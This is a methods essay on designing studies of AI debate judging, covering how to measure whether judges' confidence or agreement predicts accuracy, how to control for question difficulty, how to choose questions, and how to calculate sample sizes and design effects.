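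Question difficulty should be measured with judges who have not seen the debate, because a debate can change how hard a question is, and a useful proxy may detect that change. Suppose there are 100 questions, each of which judges would get right half the time without a debate. In 50 of the debates, the honest debater finds a decisive quotation, and judges are then right 95% of the time with a confidence of 0.90. In the other 50, the honest debater misses it, and judges are right 55% of the time with a confidence of 0.60. Confidence predicts accuracy with an AUROC of 0.77, entirely because it is higher in the debates where the honest debater found the quotation.

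Adjusting for question difficulty measured without a debate leaves the AUROC at 0.77, because the questions were equally hard. But if the researchers adjust for the share of judges who were wrong *after* the debate, they compare successful debates only with one another and failed debates only with one another. AUROC falls to 0.5, and they would wrongly conclude that confidence had merely tracked difficulty. Adjusting for debate length or for how convincing the judges found the arguments causes the same problem, because the debate affects those too.

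A difficulty score from a few judges is noisy. For a question that half of people get wrong, the standard error is 0.22 with five judges and 0.11 with twenty. Adjusting for such a score removes only part of the effect of difficulty, and the rest can still make the proxy look informative.

The score can also be nearly useless when the judges have no relevant knowledge. If they haven't read the story, for example, differences in score between questions will mostly be noise. Studies based on hidden texts may do better to give the separate group the full story and a time limit, although this measures difficulty for an informed reader, which may not match difficulty for a debate judge. Language models could provide a cheaper score, as in Zhang and colleagues' study, but people and models may struggle with different questions.

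### Stratify by difficulty

Researchers who have a difficulty score can sort the questions into strata of similar difficulty and count only pairs from the same stratum, as Zhang and colleagues did with their four levels. This method works with one judgment per question and requires no assumption about how accuracy varies with difficulty.

Wide strata leave much of the variation in difficulty uncontrolled. Suppose one stratum contains equal numbers of questions that judges get right 95% and 70% of the time, and the proxy is high for the easier kind and low for the harder kind. The proxy's AUROC in that stratum is 0.72, although it contains no information about individual judgments on the same question. Narrow strata reduce this problem but leave fewer pairs to compare. One of Zhang and colleagues' models solved 89% of a set of programming problems, leaving few questions of intermediate difficulty.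 In that case, even the best of their three confidence scores did no better than chance. Repeating the analysis with more and fewer strata is a sensible check. If AUROC keeps falling as the strata become narrower, difficulty probably explains part of what remains above chance.

### Compare the proxy with a difficulty-only baseline

Another approach measures how much the proxy adds to a prediction based on difficulty. The researchers fit one model that predicts correctness from difficulty alone and a second that also uses the proxy. They then compare the two models' AUROCs on questions they did not use for fitting.

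Bulut ran such a test on two small language models, using a procedure fixed in advance. The baseline used each problem's official difficulty level, its topic, simple counts such as text length, and which model was answering. It had an AUROC of 0.83. Adding 15 measurements from the early part of the model's reasoning raised this to 0.85, a gain of 0.026 with a 95% range of −0.054 to 0.167. The test found no clear evidence of a benefit, but it was too small to rule out a substantial one.

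The result depends on the quality of the baseline, because any difficulty the baseline misses is counted as the proxy's information. A debate study should therefore use the strongest baseline it can, and also include one that needs no answer key, such as the judge's confidence before the debate. If confidence after the debate predicts accuracy no better than confidence before it, the debate has not made confidence a better proxy, however high the AUROC.

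### Put both relations in one regression

A mixed-effects logistic regression can estimate the within-question and between-question relations together. Let *x* be a judge's confidence, and let *m* be the average confidence of all the judges who decided that question under the same protocol. The model is

log-odds of being correct = *a* + *w*(*x* − *m*) + *b* × *m* + question effect + judge effect.

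The coefficient *w* shows whether a judge who is more confident than other judges on the same question is more likely to be right. The coefficient *b* shows whether judges are right more often on questions where average confidence is higher. The random effects for question and judge allow some questions to be easier and some judges to be better than others. If the data include several protocols, the model also needs a term for each protocol.

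Suppose the researchers measure confidence in steps of ten percentage points and find that *w* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.9. If the baseline chance of being right is 75%, a judge who is ten points surer than the others on the same question has a chance of about 79%. On a question where average confidence is ten points higher, the chance is about 88%. A model with a single coefficient for confidence would blend the two effects and estimate neither correctly.

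Adding a random question effect without the term for *m* doesn't solve the problem, because the model assumes that question effects are unrelated to confidence. Easy questions tend to have both high accuracy and high confidence. A similar problem arises when judges who are generally more confident are also more accurate. The researchers can reduce it by adding each judge's average confidence to the model.

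The regression uses unanimous questions to estimate *b*, and it can include difficulty measured without the debate. But it assumes that log-odds rise linearly with confidence. With only two or three judges per question, *m* is noisy, which biases the estimate of *b* towards *w*. With one judge per question, *x* and *m* are identical and *w* can't be estimated. I would treat within-question AUROC as the main result when there are enough contested questions, and use the regression to check that it holds after adjusting for judges and protocols.

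### When difficulty is useful information

For some decisions, it doesn't matter whether a proxy detects poor judging or hard questions. In the earlier example of two questions with ten judgments each, a company that sends the low-scoring question to an expert will catch nine of the ten errors, even though the within-question AUROC is 0.5. Removing difficulty from the proxy would discard the information the company needs to choose which questions to escalate. The pooled or between-question AUROC is the right measure for this choice, preferably alongside the share of errors caught at the company's budget.

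The company should still check whether it needs the debate for this information. If judges' confidence before the debate identifies the hard questions equally well, the company could escalate those questions without debating them. A difficulty signal is also useful only if difficulty varies. A proxy that works well on a mix of easy and hard questions could fail when nearly all are hard, so the test questions should have a similar range of difficulty to those the company expects to face.

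Knowing how hard a question is doesn't help with decisions within that question, such as which of two dissenting judges to believe or how much weight to give each vote. Those decisions need a signal with a within-question AUROC above 0.5. Zhou and colleagues treated the two kinds of decision separately in a system for answering mathematics and science questions. They used certainty at the beginning of an answer, which mostly indicated difficulty, to decide how many answers to generate for each question. They weighted the votes by certainty near the end, which better indicated whether a particular answer was correct. The system reached 79.5% accuracy, against 78.7% for a simple majority of 256 answers, while generating 82% less text. Nearly all of that saving came from identifying hard questions, and the benefit of weighting the votes varied from model to model.

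## Choose the questions

A proxy that tracks difficulty can succeed only on questions that vary in difficulty, so the choice of questions affects the result. Each question needs a trustworthy answer that debaters can work out but judges can't without help, and a wrong option plausible enough to defend. If judges already know the answer, their confidence reflects that knowledge more than the debate. If the debaters don't know it, judges learn nothing from them. If nobody can defend the wrong option, judges will make too few errors to test the proxy.

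These conditions conflict. Judges are unlikely to know an obscure fact, but researchers are also more likely to get it wrong. If the wrong option is nearly as good as the right one, the debate will be close, but the answer key will be open to dispute.

### The filters behind QuALITY-HARD

Khan and colleagues, like Michael and colleagues, used QuALITY, a set of 6,737 four-option questions about long texts. To build it, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) had writers read a whole text and write questions about it. Five people then tried each question with only 45 seconds of access to the text, and three or five others tried it with no time limit. The researchers kept a question if most readers agreed on the answer and most considered it answerable and unambiguous, which removed 883 of the original 7,620. The 3,360 questions that most of the timed readers got wrong are labelled HARD.

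Khan and colleagues then applied stricter filters.

| Filter | What it removes | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than half of the timed readers were right | Questions that a quick search can answer | A narrower range of difficulty |
| Every untimed reader chose the official answer and called the question unambiguous | Many wrong or arguable answers | Fewer questions that careful readers find hard |
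| Untimed readers said that the answer needs more than a little context | Questions that a single quotation might settle | Evidence that is harder to show in short quotes |
| Only science-fiction stories | Questions that judges can answer from general knowledge | One domain, with no strong opinions |
| One question per story for human judges | Knowledge carried over from an earlier debate | A small pool |

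The last filter removes the most questions. QuALITY's public answer keys cover 1,929 HARD questions about fiction, but these come from at most 204 stories. Khan and colleagues ended up with 200 usable questions for all their human judges.

Five timed readers are too few to measure difficulty precisely. If 60% of people could answer a question in 45 seconds, there would be a 32% chance that most of the five readers would get it wrong and the question would count as HARD.

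### Contested claims, obscure technologies, code and science

Rahman and colleagues chose COVID-19, a subject on which people already had strong opinions. They started with claims that experts had checked against journal articles. GPT-4o screened the claims for six features, including a plausible false version, reliable sources, realism and no giveaways in the style, and the researchers then selected 121 by hand. Judges assessed 61% to 63% of the claims correctly before any debate, so they already had some knowledge of the subject. GPT-4o also played the debaters, so the screening may have favoured claims that it could argue about. The researchers tested claims about climate change only with AI judges, so their evidence about human judges comes only from COVID-19 claims.

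In 2026, Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as 3D bioprinting and mirror-image molecules, with ten subtopics for each. The false statements matched the true ones in length and detail. Before the debates, human judges were right 48.5% of the time, about the same as guessing.

In this set, however, the true general position on all ten developments is that scientists have achieved or are achieving them. A judge who is optimistic about technology will therefore tend to be right throughout, and a proxy that measures optimism could appear to predict good judgment. Participants couldn't learn this pattern because each judged only one debate, but a study that gives each judge several debates should include some technologies that don't exist. Subtopics also overlap, so ten of them provide less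 evidence than ten unrelated questions. For example, someone who believes that supersonic aircraft never existed will probably be wrong about several statements on them.

Code questions can have very reliable answers, because researchers can ask which of two outputs a function returns and then run the function. Getting a good debate is harder. When Khan and colleagues tried standard sets of exam questions, debaters assigned the wrong answer often conceded, because a convincing proof of a false answer is hard to write. On GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, the debaters didn't know enough to argue persuasively. Those models were from 2023, and current ones know far more science. But even a very capable debater can't defend some wrong answers, because an opponent can point to the faulty step. Wrong answers about long stories are easier to defend, because a debater can usually find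 a quotation that seems to support them. Before using code or science questions, researchers should have the debaters argue both sides of a sample and check how often they concede.

### Why removing easy questions weakens the relation

Suppose a study has 300 judgments, each about a different question. On 100 easy questions, judges report a confidence of 0.90 and get 95 right. On 100 medium ones, they report 0.75 and get 75 right, and on 100 hard ones, they report 0.60 and get 55 right. The table shows what happens if the researchers keep only some of the questions.

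| Questions kept | Judge accuracy | Correlation between confidence and accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 75% | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| Medium and hard | 65% | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| Easy and hard | 75% | 0.46 | 0.77 |

The judges behave identically in every row. For example, a confidence of 0.75 always goes with an accuracy of 75%. But without the easy questions, confidence varies less, so it can explain less of the variation in accuracy, a problem called restriction of range. The last row keeps only the extremes, which exaggerates the relation.

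A weak correlation on QuALITY-HARD is therefore not good evidence that confidence would fail to predict accuracy on a mix of easy and hard questions. Within-question AUROC is less affected by the filters because it never compares different questions, but the filters still determine which questions judges disagree about.

There is a standard correction for restriction of range. If *r* is the correlation in the study, and *u* is the proxy's standard deviation in the full pool divided by its standard deviation in the study, then

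corrected correlation = *r**u* / √(1 + *r*²(*u*² − 1)).

For the medium and hard questions, *r* is 0.21 and *u* is 1.63, so the formula gives 0.33, still below the true 0.38. The formula assumes that outcomes are equally scattered at every level of confidence, but verdicts on easy questions vary less because nearly all of them are right. Including some easy questions in the study is safer than relying on the formula.

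### When the popular answer is wrong

Misleading questions can weaken the relation and sometimes reverse it. Koriat (2008), in *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers*, traces this finding to an experiment he published in 1975. Participants matched words from languages they didn't know with English meanings, for example deciding which of *chou* and *mei* meant "beautiful" and which meant "ugly". They were right 58.1% of the time. Accuracy rose from 54% at the lowest confidence rating to 66% at the highest, so people seemed to know when their guesses were correct.

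In a follow-up, Koriat included many word pairs for which most people guess wrong. On these, participants were more confident when they were wrong than when they were right. Their confidence had followed the popular answer, which was usually right in the original experiment. Koriat found the same pattern for general-knowledge questions with two options. He also describes a memory experiment by Brewer and Sampaio in which people rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Confidence averaged 5.4 for right answers and 4.8 for wrong ones on ordinary sentences, but 5.0 for right answers and 5.8 for wrong ones on sentences designed to deceive.

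Koriat (2012), in *The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence*, proposes that people answer a question by recalling a sample of considerations from a pool they largely share with others. They are more confident when those considerations consistently favour one answer. On this account, if most of the pool favours the wrong answer, people will often choose it and be confident in it. Judges of the same debate probably share even more considerations than people usually do, since they all read the same quotations.

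The invented figures below show how much the share of misleading questions matters. On every question, 70% of judges choose the popular answer with a confidence of 0.80, and the other 30% choose the unpopular one with a confidence of 0.60. On a misleading question, the popular answer is wrong.

| Misleading questions | Judge accuracy | AUROC of confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 1.00 |
| 10% | 66% | 0.87 |
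| 30% | 58% | 0.67 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.50 |
| 70% | 42% | 0.33 |

Adding judges would not help on a misleading question. If one judge is wrong 70% of the time, the majority of a panel of five is wrong 84% of the time. Koriat (2015), in *When Two Heads Are Better Than One*, found a similar problem when he simulated pairs of people and always took the more confident person's answer. This improved accuracy when the popular answer was right and reduced it when the popular answer was wrong.

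According to *Subjective Confidence in the Response to Personality Questions*, the reversal has appeared in about 20 different tasks. But the researchers chose questions to produce it, deliberately including many whose popular answer is wrong, as *Inter-Item Differences in Metacognitive Judgments* explains. These studies show that the relation can reverse, but not how often it would in ordinary use.

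QuALITY-HARD probably contains some misleading questions, because writers earned a bonus when timed readers got a question wrong and untimed readers got it right. Not all of its questions are misleading, however. With four options, the right answer can be the most popular one even if most readers miss it.

### Selected or representative questions

Psychologists have long disagreed about whether people are overconfident or only seem so because researchers ask them unusual questions. *Probabilistic Mental Models* (Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting, 1991) argues that people judge their own knowledge well when the questions are a representative sample of a familiar environment. In one of its examples, someone who doesn't know which of two German cities has more inhabitants might choose the one with a team in the top football league. Among West German cities with more than 100,000 people,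 this clue pointed to the larger city 91% of the time.

Given 100 pairs of cities where only one city in each pair has such a team, a person who relies on the clue and reports 91% confidence will be right on 91 of them. If researchers who want a challenging quiz keep only the nine pairs where the clue fails and nine where it works, the same person will be right half the time and look badly overconfident. Peter Juslin made a similar argument in the early 1990s about the informal way researchers pick quiz questions.

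If they are right, selection could also explain much of the hard–easy effect, the tendency for people to be more overconfident on harder questions. *From a Measure of Confidence* mentions another possible explanation, that people understate their confidence because they don't want to be overconfident. Chance can also create the effect if researchers use the same answers to measure both difficulty and overconfidence, since bad luck makes a question look harder and its judges look more overconfident.

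Representative questions are a good starting point for a debate study but may not be enough. The theory of Gigerenzer and colleagues covers immediate reactions, while a debate judge reflects for several minutes. More importantly, the debaters choose much of the evidence the judge sees. A skilled dishonest debater may make an ordinary question misleading by finding a quotation that would normally be a good clue but here supports the wrong answer. The study therefore needs debaters who are as good at defending wrong answers as those the judges will face in practice.

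### Related AI judges make the same mistakes

Agreement is particularly weak evidence when the judges are related language models. Miyaguchi and Johnston (2026), in *DS@GT ARC at Touché*, studied how six models from three companies rated 4,000 responses in simulated debates on four standards. One standard was quality, which meant roughly whether a response was true and well supported. Models from the same company agreed most. The ratings of two Claude models had an average correlation of 0.84, and those of two GPT models 0.77.

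The researchers estimated each judge's accuracy from its agreement with the others, then compared these estimates with official scores based on the organizers' annotations. For quality, the rank correlation was only 0.22, or 0.29 after allowing for the similarity between related judges. All six models also scored lower on quality than a simple baseline that apparently approved every response. In one exchange, a system was supposed to challenge a user who said that the Earth is round, but it also argued that the Earth is round. All six models approved this response on every standard, and the official annotators rejected it on all of them.

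The models rated single responses rather than choosing the winner of a debate, and the official annotations are human opinions about broad standards. Still, the result is a good reason not to count several versions of one company's model as independent judges. Carro and colleagues found no significant improvement in accuracy when they expanded AI panels from three judges to seven.

### Wrong and arguable answers

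Hard questions tend to have less reliable official answers. When Pang and colleagues gave new readers unlimited time, the majority agreed with the official answer on 97.0% of the easier questions but only 89.1% of the HARD ones. Keeping only questions where every untimed reader chose the official answer helps, but this is a weak test when each question has few readers. If each reader independently has an 80% chance of choosing the official answer to an arguable question, three readers will all choose it 51% of the time, and five will all choose it 33% of the time. Michael and colleagues took 59% of their questions from the part of QuALITY that had only three untimed readers per question.

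After each debate, the researchers asked the debaters, who had read the story, whether the official answer was really correct. The debaters called it ambiguous 10% of the time and leaned towards incorrect another 3% of the time. Counting each ambiguous case as a coin flip, the researchers estimated that judges could reach at most about 92.5% accuracy, compared with the 84% they achieved in human debates. The researchers also examined the judges' errors individually and blamed a bad question for only 13% of them, although the estimated ceiling suggests that bad questions could explain almost half. The true ceiling may be higher because debaters and judges could often guess which answer the question writer had intended. Guessing this wouldn't help outside the experiment, where no question writer has marked an answer as correct.

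A few wrong labels can badly distort the results when judges are accurate. Suppose judges are right in 900 of 1,000 judgments and 5% of the labels are wrong. The study will then count 45 correct judgments as errors and 5 errors as correct. Almost a third of the 140 apparent errors will be correct judgments. If the wrong labels are unrelated to the proxy, a true AUROC of 0.75 will be measured as 0.67. But they will often be related. For example, judges may be less confident about ambiguous questions, and the proxy will then score higher because it detects bad labels.

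One of Carro and colleagues' pairs of statements shows the risk of writing questions without having experts check them. The true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The false one is that it funded research into such flights but later changed its priorities because the flights weren't viable. A well-informed judge could reasonably hesitate between the two, because the ban applied only over land and the government had funded a supersonic airliner until Congress stopped the programme in 1971.

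At least two experts with full access to the sources should check every answer before the debates begin. If researchers review the answers again afterwards, they should give the reviewers a mix of questions that judges got right and wrong, without saying which are which. Reviewing only the apparent errors would remove wrong labels that lower the judges' measured accuracy but keep those that raise it.

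### Prior knowledge and leaked answers

Prior knowledge can make confidence look like a good proxy for how well judges evaluate debates when it isn't. Suppose 20% of judges already know the answer and are very confident. The rest are right 70% of the time, and their lower confidence is unrelated to whether they are right. Confidence then predicts accuracy with an AUROC of 0.63, but only because some judges knew the answer before the debate.

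Researchers can measure judges' prior knowledge by asking them for a probability before the debate. Michael and colleagues' judges gave starting probabilities between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates. People who answered Khan and colleagues' questions without seeing a debate were right 60% of the time, though this test used only 24 questions. The wording may therefore have hinted at the correct answer, perhaps because one option was more detailed or sounded more like something from a story.

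Questions that suit human judges may not suit AI judges. On Carro and colleagues' statements, AI judges given no instructions about what to believe were right about 80% of the time before any debate, compared with 48.5% for people. Old science-fiction stories are free online, so they may be in a model's training data, and a human judge working from home could search for them. Researchers should ask judges afterwards whether they recognised the story or looked anything up.

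Answers can also leak during the debate. Michael and colleagues noticed that dishonest debaters often took longer to write, so they hid both speeches until both debaters had finished. Khan and colleagues gave both debaters the same instructions, partly because different instructions could change their styles in ways that reveal who is lying.

### Fix the shares, then reweight

A sampling frame is a plan for where the questions will come from and how many will be of each kind. A reasonable frame for a general study would take equal numbers of questions from hidden stories, little-known technologies and contested factual claims. Within each domain, it would fix the shares of easy, hard and misleading questions. The separate group that measures difficulty without the debate can also sort the questions into these kinds. Questions that over 80% of the group answer correctly could count as easy,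 those that 50% to 80% answer correctly as hard, and the rest as misleading.

If the proxy has a specific use, the frame should start with the questions that arise in that use. Hoffrage and Hertwig describe how the psychologist Egon Brunswik studied size perception by interrupting a student during her daily activities, indoors and outdoors, to ask what she was looking at. A company could similarly take a random sample of the questions it receives and pay experts to answer them. The sample would still be incomplete, because experts can't settle every question.

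Equal shares make it easier to compare different kinds of questions, but they rarely match the intended use. Researchers can correct for this by weighting each judgment by its question type's share in the intended use divided by that type's share in the study. Each pair of a correct and a wrong judgment then gets the product of the two judgments' weights. In the earlier example with equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, AUROC was 0.74. If 60% of a company's questions are easy, 30% medium and 10% hard, the weights are 1.8, 0.9 and 0.3, and AUROC becomes 0.76. If instead 10% are easy, 30% medium and 60% hard, it is 0.65.

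Reweighting makes estimates less precise. With these weights, 300 independent judgments are worth only about 217 equally weighted ones. It also can't replace a kind of question that the study left out, so no weighting of QuALITY-HARD will show how a proxy performs on easy questions. (Whether the result holds in a new domain needs a separate test.)

The share of misleading questions is the hardest to match, because nobody can count them without an answer key. The study should report results for these questions separately and recalculate the overall AUROC for a range of plausible shares. Users who estimate that 10% of their questions are misleading still need to know if the proxy stops working at 20%.

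### What a factual pool leaves out

All of this assumes that there is a correct answer to find. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, similarly assumes that AI outputs have "some in-theory knowable ground truth quality", even if people can't immediately see it. The question of whether a teacher should ignore a struggling student's cheating may not have a correct answer.

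People also bring different values to political and ethical questions. Michael and colleagues' judges had no prior opinion about the stories, and the researchers warn that debate might work differently on such issues. Koriat's explanation for confidence relies on people drawing from a shared pool of considerations, and *Subjective Confidence in the Response to Personality Questions* questions whether that holds where people have stable differences. Two judges with different values could both be confident and disagree without either having misread the debate. Low agreement would then reflect their different values, not necessarily bad judging.

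Contested factual claims are a partial substitute because they show whether a proxy still works when judges care about the answer. In the teacher's case, a proxy that passes this test might help someone decide whether to trust a verdict that ignoring the cheating would harm other students. It would provide no evidence about how to weigh that harm against the student's need to pass.

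## Assign judges to questions and calculate how many judgments are needed

After choosing their questions, researchers need to decide how many judgments to collect and which judges will see which debates. The weaker the relation they want to detect between a signal and judge accuracy, the more judgments they need. A study's power is its chance of detecting a relation that exists. Researchers commonly aim for 80% power, with a two-sided significance threshold of 5%.

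### If every judgment were independent

In the simplest case, every judgment has its own judge and its own question. To detect a correlation of *r* between the proxy and correctness, the number of judgments needed is

n = ((z_α + z_β) / atanh *r*)² + 3,

where z_α is 1.96 for a 5% threshold and z_β is 0.84 for 80% power. The function atanh *r* is half the natural log of (1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*). It converts the correlation to a scale on which the standard error is about 1/√(n − 3), whatever the size of *r*.

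| *r* | AUROC at 75% accuracy | Judgments for 80% power | Judgments for 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.57 | 783 | 1,047 |
| 0.2 | 0.63 | 194 | 259 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 85 | 113 |

Halving the correlation roughly quadruples the number of judgments needed. The formula assumes that both measures are normally distributed. Correctness has only two values, but the formula is still accurate enough for planning when the correlation is modest.

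Planning with AUROC gives nearly the same answer. Hanley and McNeil's general formula for its standard error, with *C* correct and *W* wrong judgments and a true AUROC of *A*, is

SE² = [*A*(1 − *A*) + (*C* − 1)(Q₁ − *A*²) + (*W* − 1)(Q₂ − *A*²)] / (*C* × *W*).

Q₁ is the probability that two randomly chosen correct judgments both score above one randomly chosen wrong judgment, and Q₂ is the probability that one randomly chosen correct judgment scores above two randomly chosen wrong ones. If the researchers don't have the scores yet, they can use the approximations Q₁ = *A*/(2 − *A*) and Q₂ = 2*A*²/(1 + *A*).

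Suppose a study has 200 judgments at 75% accuracy, so 150 are correct and 50 are wrong, and the true AUROC is 0.63. Then Q₁ is 0.460, Q₂ is 0.487, and

SE² = [0.233 + 149 × 0.063 + 49 × 0.090] / 7,500 = 0.00187.

The standard error is 0.043, or 0.045 if the scores are normally distributed. A typical 95% range would run from about 0.55 to 0.71. This study would usually show that the proxy is better than chance, but the range would be too wide to distinguish a nearly useless proxy from a fairly good one. Halving the width of the range would take about 800 judgments.

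Planning for a fixed *r* can lead to too few judgments when judges are accurate. At 90% accuracy, an AUROC of 0.63 corresponds to a correlation of only 0.14, which takes about 400 independent judgments to detect instead of 194.

### When judgments share a question

Two judgments on the same question usually provide less information than two judgments on different questions. The difference depends on the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variance in a measure that lies between groups, such as questions. The ICC of correctness would be 0 if accuracy were 75% on every question, and 1 if judges were always right on some questions and always wrong on the others.

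The design effect is the factor by which dependence inflates the variance of an estimate. For the relation between a proxy and correctness, with *m* judgments on each question, it is approximately

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC of the proxy × ICC of correctness.

The formula multiplies the two ICCs because a second judgment on a question repeats the evidence of the first only if the two are similar in both proxy score and correctness. If average confidence were the same on every question, its ICC would be 0 and the design effect would be 1, even if some questions were much harder than others.

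If five judges decide each question, the ICC of confidence is 0.3 and the ICC of correctness is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 1.24. To detect a correlation of 0.2, the study then needs 194 × 1.24 = 241 judgments, which takes 49 questions. A score with one value per question, such as stability, has an ICC of 1. This raises the design effect to 1.8, so the study needs 350 judgments on 70 questions.

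An ICC of 0.2 for correctness is a reasonable planning value. The earlier pool of easy, medium and hard questions, with accuracies of 95%, 75% and 55%, has an ICC of 0.14, and adding some misleading questions would raise it. Michael and colleagues held more than one debate on some questions, which allows a rough check. The variance of correctness was 0.13 across all their human debates and averaged 0.15 among debates on the same question. If some questions had been much harder than others, the variance within questions should have been lower than the overall variance. But at most 49 of their roughly 107 questions could have had more than one debate, which is too few to rule out an ICC of 0.2. They also filtered out the easier questions, so a broader pool would probably have a higher ICC than theirs.

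### More judges cannot replace more questions

Each question provides a limited amount of information, however many judges answer it. For a question-level score, if correctness has an ICC of 0.2, even unlimited judges on one question provide only as much information as 1/0.2, or five, independent judgments. A study with 30 questions is therefore equivalent to at most 150 independent judgments, too few to detect a correlation of 0.2 with 80% power. Detecting it requires at least 39 questions, regardless of the number of judges.

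The psychologists Jacob Westfall, David Kenny and Charles Judd pointed out in 2014 that in experiments where a sample of people respond to a sample of stimuli, adding people increases statistical power only up to a limit set by the number of stimuli.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes the same limit for tests of language models. It treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger imaginary pool. In one example, the chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Collecting four answers per question instead of one halves the variance of the estimated accuracy, but no number of answers can reduce it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. In another example, a test compares two models on 198 questions. Collecting ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest difference the test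 can reliably detect from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. By the same formula, unlimited answers would reduce it only to about 6.6.

### When judgments share a judge

Most debate studies use each judge many times, so judgments also cluster by judge. Judges and questions are then crossed, which means that each judge sees many questions and many judges see each question. If each judge makes *k* judgments, the design effect has a second term:

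design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *q* + (*k* − 1) × *j*.

Here *q* is the product of the two ICCs between questions, as before, and *j* is the same product between judges.

Some people give high confidence ratings to almost everything, so the ICC of confidence between judges could easily be 0.4. Accuracy probably varies less between judges. Michael and colleagues fitted a model in which judges differ in skill, and its estimates correspond to an ICC of about 0.03 for human debates and about 0.3 for AI consultancies, though the consultancy figure comes from only 76 judgments. If we cautiously assume an ICC of 0.05 for debates, *j* is 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.02.

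If each judge makes 15 judgments and each question has five judges, the design effect for confidence is 1 + 4 × 0.06 + 14 × 0.02 = 1.52, and the study needs 295 judgments. The judge term (0.28) is larger than the question term (0.24), even though *j* is a third of *q*, because each judge makes three times as many judgments as each question receives. A question-level score avoids the judge term if every judge sees a similar mix of questions, because the score then has no variance between judges.

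### Many questions or several judges on each

The design effect is smallest with one judge per question, but a within-question analysis, which compares judges only with others on the same question, needs at least two. This analysis must estimate each question's average from the same data, which uses up one judgment per question. Two judgments on a question therefore provide one independent comparison, and five provide four.

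The table shows how many questions a study needs to detect a correlation of 0.2, with the total number of judgments in brackets. It uses the question ICCs above and leaves out dependence between judgments by the same judge.

| Judges per question | Confidence, all judgments | Question-level score, all judgments | Confidence, within questions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 194 (194) | 194 (194) | Impossible |
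| 2 | 103 (206) | 117 (234) | 193 (386) |
| 3 | 73 (219) | 91 (273) | 97 (291) |
| 5 | 49 (245) | 70 (350) | 49 (245) |
| 10 | 30 (300) | 55 (550) | 22 (220) |

Five judges per question is a good compromise. Compared with one judge per question, it takes 26% more judgments to test confidence overall and 80% more to test a question-level score, but it makes the within-question analysis practical. With ten judges per question, the within-question analysis would need slightly fewer judgments, but the study would depend on only 22 questions.

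The last column is probably optimistic, because the relation within questions is likely to be weaker than the overall relation. Zhou and colleagues found a within-question AUROC of 0.583 for a language model's certainty, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.13 at 75% accuracy. With five judges per question, detecting that correlation would take about 120 questions, and detecting a correlation of 0.1 would take 196 questions, or 980 judgments.

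A study of majority verdicts needs even more questions because each panel produces only one verdict. Detecting a correlation of 0.2 between panel agreement and a correct majority takes 194 questions, regardless of panel size.

### How to assign the judges

Khan and colleagues gave all 21 judges the same 47 questions and used a Latin square to vary the protocol. In a Latin square, each protocol appears once in every row and column. With four judges and four questions, the arrangement could look like this.

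| Judge | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J1 | Debate | Consultancy | Interactive debate | Interactive consultancy |
| J2 | Consultancy | Interactive debate | Interactive consultancy | Debate |
| J3 | Interactive debate | Interactive consultancy | Debate | Consultancy |
| J4 | Interactive consultancy | Debate | Consultancy | Interactive debate |

No judge sees a question twice. Every protocol uses the same questions and judges, so a difference between protocols can't come from one having easier questions or better judges.

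The researchers also randomised the order of the questions, the order of the answers and the side each consultant defended. They deliberately did not give each judge an equal number of honest and dishonest consultants, because a judge who had agreed with the first several would then have had a reason to distrust the rest.

If there are more questions than each judge can handle, the researchers should rotate the panels so that the same people don't always judge together. With fixed panels, it is hard to tell whether a panel had difficult questions or weak judges.

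Judges of the same question can read the same debate or different ones. Khan and colleagues generated a new transcript for every judgment, so two judges with the same question and protocol read different debates. This makes their errors less dependent, since one bad debate can mislead only one judge. But the researchers could not tell whether combining several verdicts helped because it cancelled out judges' mistakes or debaters' mistakes. A study of panel agreement should have the whole panel read the same debate on each question and, if the budget allows, have a second panel judge a new debate on some of the questions.

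Carro and colleagues instead had each participant judge a single debate. This removes dependence between judgments by the same judge, but it requires a new recruit for every judgment and makes it impossible to separate a judge's general level of confidence from their confidence in one verdict. The researchers recruited about 690 people to get 507 usable responses, so a similar study should expect to lose about a quarter of its participants.

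### Don't select judges for agreeing with one another

Khan and colleagues began with 30 judges and kept 21 after a trial of 24 questions each. They removed everyone in the bottom quarter for agreement with the consensus and anyone whose written explanations they rated as low quality. They wanted to avoid using the answer key for difficult questions because no key would exist in real use. They later found that ranking the judges by agreement gave very similar results to ranking them by accuracy.

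That was a sensible way to find good judges, but it would distort a test of whether agreement predicts accuracy. Suppose 70% of recruits are right 85% of the time, the other 30% guess, and everyone's errors are independent. In panels of three drawn from all recruits, agreement predicts with an AUROC of 0.70 whether the majority is right. If a filter removes everyone who guesses, the AUROC rises to 0.80. A company that plans to use an unfiltered panel but relies on the higher figure would overestimate how well agreement predicts accuracy.

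The filter can also distort the result in the other direction. On a misleading question, it may remove a judge who rejects the popular wrong answer, because that judge disagrees with the consensus. The remaining judges would then agree more often on wrong answers.

Researchers can avoid both problems by screening judges on something unrelated to agreement. Carro and colleagues used an attention check about an uncontroversial point in the debate and excluded people who finished too quickly. Researchers can also screen judges by their accuracy on a separate set of easy questions with known answers. If a study does filter by agreement, it should also report results for the judges it removed, so those judges need to complete at least part of the main test.

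### Standard errors that allow for dependence

Design effects help researchers plan, but the final analysis should estimate dependence from the data. A clustered standard error does this by allowing judgments in the same group to be correlated. It can be much larger than the ordinary standard error. Miller calculated both for a language model on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one, so the questions gave only as much precision as about 1,030 independent questions. On another reading test, the ratio was 1.10.

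The group should be the largest unit that judgments share. If judges answer several questions about each story, the analysis should cluster by story, because a confusing story can make all its questions harder.

In 1997, the biostatistician Nancy Obuchowski extended this idea to ROC curves, for medical studies in which one patient supplies several images. The steps for a debate study are as follows.

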